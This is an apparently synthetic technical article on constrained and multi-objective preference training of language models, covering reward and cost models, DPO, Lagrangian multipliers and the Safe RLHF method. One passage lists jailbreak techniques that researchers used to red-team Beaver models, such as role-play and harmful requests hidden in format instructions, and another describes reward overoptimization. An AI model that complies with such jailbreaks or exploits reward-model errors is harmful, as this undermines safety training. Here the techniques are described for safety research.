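# Constrained and multi-objective training of language models on human preferences

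## Training a language model for more than one goal

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and answers a prompt by drawing a continuation from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example questions and answers so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Preference training then makes responses that people judge to be good more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in making current models, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training is used for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone or tact.

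People's preferences can conflict. When someone asks for a politician's home address, the most useful reply gives it and the safest reply declines. A model trained only for helpfulness will help people do damage, while a model trained only against harm will refuse ordinary questions. Constrained and multi-objective training methods keep such goals separate and give the developer some control over how much of one to trade for the other. These methods all build on the same few tools.

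### Preference pairs and reward models

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a person's judgement of which response is better. To turn such judgements into a training signal, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person picks one response over the other:

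P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when it scores below.

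Lambert points out that only differences in score matter here, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. This is not a problem when the aim is only to raise scores, but a limit such as "harm no greater than zero" requires a meaningful zero. A cost model, a network that scores how harmful a response is, therefore needs labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe, in addition to comparisons.

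### RLHF, the KL penalty and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the language model to raise the scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions in a changing environment. The standard version for language models is much simpler, as Lambert explains, because the prompt is the situation, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action.

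Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. RLHF then looks for the π that achieves

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π generates. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. For one prompt it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β holds the model close to the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

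Training includes the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors. Researchers call the resulting decline in real quality overoptimization.

If π may be any probability distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution, and most of what follows rests on it. For a single prompt, the objective is the average under π of

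r − β · log(π / π₀)

Let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the expression above rearranges into

−β · log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z)) + β · log Z

The average of the left-hand part is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The term with Z does not depend on π. So the best possible model is

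π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, runs this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r = β · log(π/π₀) + β · log Z. The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

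−log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

This loss does not use a separate reward model, and training on it requires no sampling, so DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. But the model learns from responses that earlier or different models generated, which Lambert gives as one likely reason reinforcement learning can still reach better results.

Dividing the closed form for one response by the closed form for another shows that preference training multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(reward gap / β). With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model made the worse response five times as likely as the better one, the worse response is still more likely after perfect training. Building on this point, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of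 DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is already good enough. That claim looks too strong, since the cancellation above holds whatever the reference model is. But they are right that the optimum can rank two responses in the opposite order from the people who compared them.

### What a single label hides

The training described so far uses a single score. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) shows why one score may not be enough, using two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. One is thorough and well organized, while the other refuses and warns of the legal consequences. Which answer annotators prefer depends on what they are asked, because the first is more helpful and the second is less harmful. If they are asked only which is "better", they have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness themselves, and the label doesn't record how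 they did it.

More information is lost when annotators disagree. If half of them choose the thorough answer and half the refusal, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both the same score. Two nearly identical answers to a harmless question would also get equal scores. A reward model trained on such labels cannot distinguish pairs where the choice matters a great deal from pairs where it doesn't matter.

Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately shows how much of one a response gives up for the other. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples in which higher is better on both scales. When a user asks for a senator's home address, a response that provides it scores 9.63 on helpfulness and −30.25 on harmlessness, while a refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. When a user asks for help with a phishing site, a response that declines but offers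 legitimate guidance scores 11.81 and 12.31, while a bare refusal scores −5.06 and 18.50. Providing the address adds about 10 points of helpfulness but loses about 45 of harmlessness, whereas offering guidance adds about 17 and loses about 6. A bare refusal is therefore better for the first request but not for the second.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, collected human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. Unrelated goals would have produced results near chance, so the two datasets often favoured opposite qualities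 in a response.

Mixing the datasets worked better than this might suggest, at least for large models. When the team raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They guessed that a large enough network learns to recognize the kind of request and apply the matching standard.

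More recent work on small models finds more damage from combining the two goals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness pairs, some on harmlessness pairs and some on both. On a hard set of ordinary chat comparisons, the helpfulness-only models picked the right response 96% of the time and the mixed models 94%. On a test of rejecting answers that look helpful but miss the instruction, the harmlessness-only models scored 74%, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%, so the mixed models lost the benefit of harmlessness training on this test. Across tasks, the mixed models were right on roughly 57% to 62% of the cases that at least one single-goal model got right. This is a demanding standard because it pools the successes of two models. But even when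 the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero.

All of those models were small (versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2), and Bai and colleagues had cautioned against extrapolating from small models to large ones. The goals also don't conflict everywhere, since a rude or confused answer is bad for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports only a mild trade-off, and finds that tuning for helpfulness and tuning for harmlessness move a model in moderately similar directions.

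The best argument for scoring helpfulness and harm separately applies even if a reward model that combines them is perfectly accurate. The combined model has a built-in trade-off between the two, set by whatever data it happened to be trained on. Nobody can tell what that trade-off is by inspecting the model, and changing it means collecting or reweighting data and training again.

### A weighted sum or a constraint

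Once there are separate scores, a developer can combine them in two basic ways.

One is scalarization, which combines several objectives into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. The objective weights set how much each goal counts. In the two examples above, let helpfulness have weight 1 and harmlessness weight w. The refusal beats the home address whenever w exceeds 0.22, because the refusal scores 10.09 points lower on helpfulness but 45.38 points higher on harmlessness. The bare refusal beats the legitimate guidance only when w exceeds 2.73. Any weight between those values gives the sensible answer in both cases. However, these thresholds apply only to these particular scoring models, so developers have to find a suitable weight by trial.

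Different weights on the objectives produce different models. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Choosing weights amounts to choosing a point on that front, but the developer cannot predict from the weights alone how helpful or harmful the resulting model will be.

The alternative is to maximize one objective and put a limit on the other. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead to new states, a starting distribution, a reward, and a discount on later rewards. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is feasible if its expected total cost stays within every limit, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected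 reward. For single-turn RLHF, in which one response is the whole episode, this shrinks to a short statement:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b

Here c is the cost model's score and b is the cost budget, the highest average cost that the constraint allows. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter condition.

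To solve such a problem, one folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[c] − b)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, sets how heavily cost is penalized. Training looks for the π that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. If the model's average cost is above the limit b, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L, so λ increases. If the average cost is below b, λ decreases, to zero if necessary. At the point where the maximization over π and the minimization over λ balance, the model is the best one that stays within the limit, provided that some model has an average cost strictly below b.

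For a fixed λ, the terms in r and c merge into a single score, r − λc. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF in just these terms: it treats r − λc as a new reward and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. The derivation of the best model then carries over with no change except the score, and gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

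with Z(x) again the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Training with a constraint thus leads back to a weighted sum, with weight 1 on reward and −λ on cost. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) writes both approaches in one formula, with fixed weights on the objectives to maximize and a multiplier for each constraint. In practice, a developer using a weighted sum chooses λ and learns the average cost after training, while a developer using a constraint sets a limit on the average cost and training has to find λ.

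The right value of the multiplier λ is easy to find in principle. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the average cost of the best model for a given λ never rises as λ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If the model already meets the budget b at λ = 0, the multiplier stays at zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, one can raise λ until the average cost equals b.

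These results describe an ideal case. Li and colleagues stress that a real network has a limited set of parameters and may be unable to represent the exact optimum, and that the optimization loses the structure the proofs rely on. The formula is most useful for showing what training moves toward.

### Three responses to one prompt

To illustrate the formula, suppose that a prompt asks for something dangerous and the reference model has three possible responses, each with probability one third.

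| Response | Reward r | Cost c |
|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 2 | 2 |
| Careful partial answer | 1 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 |

Let β = 1 and the budget b = 0. The reference model's average cost is (2 − 1 − 3)/3 ≈ −0.67, so it starts within the budget.

When λ = 0, training ignores cost. The equal reference probabilities cancel, so each response gets a weight of exp(r), which is 7.389 for the harmful answer, 2.718 for the careful one and 1 for the refusal. The weights sum to 11.107, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average cost is 0.665 × 2 − 0.245 × 1 − 0.090 × 3, or about 0.82. The model met the budget before training, but training for helpfulness alone has pushed it well over.

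The score r − λc is 2 − 2λ for the harmful answer, 1 + λ for the careful answer and 3λ for the refusal. Raising λ through a few values shows where the average cost crosses zero.

| λ | Harmful | Careful | Refusal | Average reward minus KL penalty | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.581 | 0.289 | 0.130 | 1.29 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.491 | 0.329 | 0.180 | 1.24 | 0.11 |
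| 0.228 | 0.465 | 0.339 | 0.197 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.242 | 1.14 | −0.29 |

The average cost crosses zero at λ ≈ 0.228. The three scores there are 1.544, 1.228 and 0.684, and their exponentials are 4.683, 3.414 and 1.982. Dividing these by their sum, 10.079, gives the probabilities in the table. The average cost is then 0.929 − 0.339 − 0.590 = 0. Every row is on the Pareto front between the last two columns, meaning no other model matches its average cost and has a higher reward after the KL penalty.

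Whether the developer fixes the weight or the budget matters when the reference model changes. Suppose the reference model in the example instead gave the harmful answer half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Keeping the weight λ at 0.228 would produce an average cost of 0.63, while keeping the budget at zero would raise λ to about 0.39.

A model can meet its cost budget and still give the harmful answer more often than any other. At the exact solution of the constrained problem, the full harmful answer has a probability of 0.465, the highest of the three responses. A model that always gave the careful answer would have an average cost of −1 and never do harm, but putting all the probability on one of three responses carries a KL penalty of log 3, about 1.10. Its reward minus that penalty is −0.10, compared with 1.21 for the constrained optimum. The odds of the harmful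 answer against the careful one are exp(1 − 3λ), so the two become equally likely only when λ reaches one third, and the average cost reaches zero at a smaller λ.

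## Safe RLHF: separate reward and cost models with a multiplier

In 2023, Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, a complete training method for the constrained problem. People label responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and a separate network learns to score each quality. Reinforcement learning then raises the helpfulness score while a multiplier λ keeps the average harm score within a budget. The group ran this cycle three times on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 example instructions. Alpaca suited the purpose because it could give both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, giving annotators answers to compare.

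### Labelling helpfulness and harm separately

The annotators first checked an exchange of one prompt and one response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, theft, privacy violations, self-harm and child abuse. They could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked three to six different responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Every pair of responses counted as a comparison, so a prompt with six responses gave 15 comparisons of each kind.

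*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling rules in more detail. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so an exchange that starts with a malicious question can still be labelled safe if the answer defuses it. They judge helpfulness without considering harm. In the harmlessness ranking, they must place every safe response above every unsafe one. This keeps the rankings consistent with the safety labels, which matters because one cost model has to fit both.

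The labels reflect the judgement of a fairly small group. Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, all of whom had to match the researchers' own answers at least 90% of the time on a test. The researchers also rechecked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. These checks make the labels more consistent, but they also mean that the labels largely follow the researchers' own view of what is safe. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

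The group released its data, and other researchers have used it widely. The larger version of BeaverTails has about 334,000 safety labels on 99,734 distinct exchanges, or just over three labels each, and about 362,000 comparisons for each of the two qualities. Annotators marked about 55% of the exchanges unsafe. An overlapping team later built *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 265,000 exchanges from 44,600 prompts, sorts harm into 19 finer categories, and grades it as minor, moderate or severe. People and an AI system labelled these exchanges together, which the team says made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails.

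### A reward model, a cost model and a zero line

Both scoring models start as LLaMA-7B. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons alone, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons, with the more harmful response in the winner's place, so a higher score means more harm. Its loss has two extra terms that use the safety labels. Let s be +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, the loss is

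−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂))

The extra terms are small when unsafe responses have costs well above zero and safe responses have costs well below it.

Suppose y₁ is unsafe and y₂ is safe. A cost model that scores them 5 and 3 has the same comparison loss as one that scores them 1 and −1, because the gap is 2 in both cases. But 5 and 3 put both responses on the unsafe side of zero, so the safety terms total about 3.06 for those scores, compared with about 0.63 for 1 and −1.

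The safety labels also put the costs for different prompts on one scale. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so if the cost model were trained on comparisons alone, one could add 10 to every cost for one prompt and subtract 10 from every cost for another without changing any predicted comparison. The average cost that the constraint limits would then depend partly on arbitrary offsets.

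Dai and colleagues show that the extra terms still fit the Bradley-Terry model. They imagine a virtual response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. An unsafe response should "beat" it in a comparison of harm, and the Bradley-Terry probability of that is

σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y))

A safe response should lose to y₀, and the model assigns this outcome probability σ(−c(x, y)). In both cases the probability can be written as σ(s · c(x, y)), the quantity in the extra terms. Nobody has to write y₀, because a response's safety label already determines whether it should win or lose against y₀. So σ(c) is roughly the model's estimate of the chance that annotators would call a response unsafe. A cost of 0 means a 50% chance, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

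The reward and cost models were useful but far from perfect. Dai and colleagues tested each round's models on held-out comparisons and also trained "unified" models on data from all three rounds.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the more helpful response | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model picks the more harmful response | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
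| Cost model puts a response on the correct side of zero | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Guessing would get half of the comparisons right, so about 75% is a moderate score, though annotators often disagree about which response is better. The last row, accuracy about the zero line, bears more directly on the constraint. It fell by around ten points after the first round, leaving about one response in seven on the wrong side. The likely cause is that the prompts became harder when they began to include attacks that researchers had designed to defeat the current model, although the paper doesn't test this.

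Two other checks support the design. In the BeaverTails data, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the reward model's scores and the safety labels, which suggests that the helpfulness labels stayed separate from judgements of harm. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of individual exchanges and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between grade 3, the highest that counted as unsafe, and grade 4. So the cost model's zero was close to the boundary people set between safe and unsafe, at least on average.

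*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that mixing comparisons and safety labels is a mistake, because when annotators compare two harmless responses, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. It gives two examples of responses labelled safe that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. But ranking two safe responses doesn't require either cost to be positive, since costs of −2 and −4 satisfy both the comparison and the labels. Errors like these are also expected at an accuracy of about 85%, so the two examples are weak evidence that the comparisons caused them.

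### From a limit on every response to a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the strict condition on every response into the objective itself:

maximize E[r(x, y)], subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y that the model generates

Taken literally, a language model can hardly meet this condition, because it gives some probability, however small, to almost any text. The average condition that replaced it is

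E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

which is the same as E[c(x, y)] ≤ b with b = −d. They set b to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the other two.

### The training loop

The reinforcement learning stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the model in many small steps. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models each score every finished response. Both scores go to the response's last token (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and each token also receives its share of the KL penalty.

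The group split that penalty evenly between the two scores. Over a whole response this gives

reward signal: r − (β/2) · log(π/π₀)

cost signal: c + (β/2) · log(π/π₀)

PPO then assigns credit or blame to each token using an advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was after the token than predicted before it. Safe RLHF estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost. If a model answers a dangerous request with "Sure, the steps are", those tokens probably raise both expected helpfulness and expected harm, which a single score would hide. PPO also clips the update, so changing a token's probability by more than about 10% in one step gains little.

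The update subtracts λ times the cost part from the reward part and divides the result by 1 + λ. The two halves of the KL penalty combine, and the signal for a response becomes

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π₀)

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the weights on reward and cost into shares of a fixed total. When λ is 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and when λ is 3, cost gets three quarters. The division keeps the signal from growing without limit as λ rises.

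This differs slightly from the constrained objective in the previous section, where the best model multiplied each response's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), up to rescaling. Here β becomes β(1 + λ)/2, so the two agree only at λ = 1, and a higher λ also holds the model closer to the reference. The difference may not matter much in practice, because small steps and a short training run probably do more than the KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. At λ = 1, a gap of 1 in r − c would then multiply the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if training reached the exact optimum.

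Training also includes a loss on the original Alpaca instruction data, so that the model keeps its general abilities. The group would have preferred LLaMA's pretraining data, but Meta had not released it. The algorithm updates λ by comparing a moving average of the cost with the budget.

Safe RLHF takes a lot of computing. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticizes it for having to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. PPO also needs the frozen reference model, and predictions of expected reward and expected cost to compute the two advantages.

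### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues called the models from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they collected new responses from the latest model, paid annotators to label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. They used the previous round's model as the reference for the KL penalty, so the penalty limited drift within a round but not the total drift from Alpaca.

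Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model by hand and added the prompts that worked to the training set. They describe four kinds of successful attack. In one, the model refused but included harmful information in the refusal. The others asked it to play a role, asked it to list the advantages of something harmful, or hid the harmful part inside instructions about format. For example, Beaver-v1 gave no harmful answer when asked directly for a racist judgement, but it could write a Python program that rated government officials by race. Beaver-v3 declined to write the program.

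Annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. They also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the resulting Elo scores put Beaver-v3 363.86 points above Alpaca for helpfulness and 237.98 above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness. When GPT-4 made the same comparisons, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

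Plots of reward against cost show responses moving towards lower cost in the first two rounds. In the third round, when most responses were already safe, they moved mainly towards higher reward. This is the expected pattern for an algorithm that lowers λ once the model is within its cost budget, although the prompts and scoring models also changed between rounds.

A fall from 53% to 2% is too large to attribute to noise, but the evaluation was not very independent. The authors wrote part of the evaluation set, which also included 10% of the prompts from each round of attacks. The plots of reward and cost come from the group's own unified scoring models, which share training data with the models that guided PPO. The project's own crowdworkers marked the final responses safe or unsafe. The 2.45% figure is therefore good evidence that the model learned the project's standard of safety, and weaker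 evidence that outsiders would judge it safe.

A different problem with GPT-4's harmlessness scores is that they partly measure helpfulness. Under GPT-4's instructions, a response that already avoids all the harms should also try to offer more helpful information, so a bare refusal could lose to a safe and informative answer. This may be a sensible way to judge an assistant, but it makes GPT-4's two ratings less separate than the human labels were meant to be.

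The study is also narrow. All conversations had a single turn, and the authors leave longer ones to future work. They tested one family of 7-billion-parameter models, built on LLaMA, which was already a generation old when the paper appeared. They describe the financial cost as substantial.

### How much the separation adds

Separate labels could help because annotators find them easier to give. Dai and colleagues report that agreement among annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers inspected the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and less than 80% of the overall ones.

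The evidence on agreement between annotators is weaker than it looks. The annotators could see the safety labels when they ranked responses for harmlessness, and had to put safe ones above unsafe ones, so part of their agreement comes from that rule. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, which uses the same two-stage scheme, Ji and colleagues report 62.39% agreement on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as the 61.65% for a single label. The two sets contain different responses, so the comparison is rough, but separate questions don't guarantee better agreement. Annotators agreed much more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether an exchange was safe.

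Training results favour separation more strongly. In the BeaverTails experiments, GPT-4 compared several versions of the trained model with Alpaca-7B. The percentages are how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model.

| Training signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model plus cost model | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Reward model plus the highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
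| Reward model plus the average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One model trained on overall preferences | 65.07% | 68.64% |

The two middle rows replace the cost model with safety classifiers, one for each category of harm. Dai and colleagues similarly used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and it also reduced harm much less than their cost model did. One likely reason is that a classifier learns only whether a response is harmful, so it gives PPO little signal to favor a mildly harmful answer over a terrible one. The comparisons provide that signal. Averaging the 14 classifiers did worst. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a response that falls into several categories is not necessarily worse than one that falls into a single category. These results count against the proposal in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* to learn costs from safety labels alone,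 though a better classifier might close the gap.

The last row is harder to interpret because that version lacked both the multiplier and the separate labels. Dai and colleagues also combined their separate scores using fixed weights, which did worse than a learned λ, so some of the advantage may come from how training balances the scores.

The gap is also much smaller in later data. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues trained three generations of Alpaca, once with separate labels and a multiplier and once with ordinary RLHF on single labels of overall preference. In win rate against the untrained model, the version with separate labels led by 3 to 6 percentage points on helpfulness. On harmlessness it led by 0.4 points for the first Alpaca and by more than 5 points for the other two. The corresponding leads in the BeaverTails experiments were about 20 and 14 points. Annotators followed more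 detailed guidelines for the single labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which may explain most of the change. Separation seems to help in both cases, but a good part of its original advantage may have come from the poor quality of the single labels it was compared with.

### Later uses of the recipe

Researchers still use this project's data and models in experiments. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) tests its safety method on Alpaca-7B with 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unified Beaver reward and cost models to train Pythia-70m, a model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B. These choices make results easier to compare but provide little evidence about whether the recipe works on current models.

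*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains reward and cost models on the same kind of separate labels and applies the method to newer, fairly small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B). It replaces the limit on average cost with a limit that should hold with high probability. It also drops the safety terms from the cost model's loss and trains on comparisons alone. This makes the zero point of the cost arbitrary again, so a limit on cost doesn't correspond to any line that annotators drew between safe and unsafe.

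The most complete later application is *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which applied the recipe to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, three vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters each. Ji, Chen and colleagues found that safe-or-unsafe labels worked badly because annotators looked at different parts of an image and reached different conclusions. They therefore graded safety on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 and added an adjustable weight to the safety terms in the cost loss.

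Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model picked the better response 82.2% of the time, while the cost model was right only 54.5% of the time, barely above chance. With 15,000 comparisons, the cost model reached 79.3% and gave 87.8% of responses a cost with the correct sign. Doubling the data from there added only one or two points. Training was also less stable than with text alone, and the group had to cap λ to keep the model from collapsing.

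After training, all three models beat their starting versions across five benchmarks, winning between 53% and 85% of comparisons on safety and between 58% and 87% on helpfulness. On the paper's own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 trained only for safety won 95.7% of the safety comparisons, against 57.9% for the constrained version. The constrained method's contribution is to improve both safety and helpfulness. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged all of these comparisons, and the paper also defends using it to label training data. If it did much of the labelling, the results partly reflect how well the models learned GPT-4o's preferences.

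Evidence for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, is less direct. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made these models safer and better at reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning gave unstable safety gains and weakened their reasoning. But it describes training on feedback from existing reward models and doesn't mention a cost budget, so its results support reinforcement learning for safety more than they support the Safe RLHF method.

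Robotics also uses constrained training. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes how SafeVLA trains such a model to complete tasks while keeping each of several kinds of safety cost within a limit. These costs build up over many actions, so the problem is a full constrained Markov decision process rather than the single-step version used for chat.

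According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), training with a multiplier on expected cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. ShieldVLA instead estimates which states are still safe. It pursues the task while the robot is inside that region and switches to recovery near its edge. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, it reports cutting total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raising the task success rate by 0.13. This approach can use the robot's ability to change course partway through a task, which a limit on the average score of finished responses can't do.

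## Setting the cost budget, and how the multiplier behaves

Training with a cost budget works only if the limit means what the developer thinks it means and the multiplier λ gets close to the right value before training ends.

### What a budget of −3 means

In Safe RLHF the budget b limits the average cost that a neural network assigns to a model's responses. A cost of −3 corresponds to roughly a 5% chance that annotators would call a response unsafe, but setting b = −3 doesn't limit harmful responses to 5%. A model that scores −3 on every response meets this budget, and so does a model that scores −4 on 80% of its responses and +1 on the other 20%, even though scores above zero are on the unsafe side.

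The mismatch arises because the estimated chance of harm levels off at low costs while the cost score keeps falling. Lowering a response's cost from −4 to −8 reduces its estimated chance of being unsafe by less than two percentage points. It also frees four points of budget, which lets another response's cost rise from −3 to +1, where the estimated chance of being unsafe is 73%.

The same b can also be stricter under one cost model than under another. For a pair that the cost model already ranks and labels correctly, doubling all the scores lowers the loss, so scores grow during training until the model's mistakes or the end of training stop them. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on squared scores, which pulls them towards zero, with a coefficient of 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the next two. If one cost model's scores were half as large as another's, both would rank responses identically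 and put zero in the same place, but a budget of −3 on the smaller scale would be as strict as −6 on the larger one. Only a budget of zero stays equally strict when the costs are rescaled.

Answers to ordinary requests usually have very low costs, so adding more of these requests to the training mix leaves more room in the budget for harmful answers to dangerous requests.

A budget on the share of flagged responses would be easier to interpret, because anyone can check that share by labelling more responses. The share that crowdworkers flagged fell from about 53% for Alpaca-7B to 2% for Beaver-v3. In the same framework, such a budget would set the cost to 1 for a flagged response and 0 for any other, with b = 0.02 for a limit of 2%.

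Limiting the share of flagged responses has its own problems. Training would do little to favor a mildly harmful answer over a terrible one, as with the safety classifiers that did poorly as cost signals. The signal for λ would be noisy, because at a true rate of 2% a batch of 32 responses contains no flagged response about half the time. The flagging would also have to be accurate, and the cost models in the later rounds put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero, an error rate far too high to enforce a 2% limit.

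A developer who trains on scores still has to find out by experiment what rate of harm a given budget b produces. Choosing a budget means searching for a threshold instead of a weight, though the threshold adapts better when the reference model changes.

### Safe RLHF's settings and update rule

Dai and colleagues used these settings in their three rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
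|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget b | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
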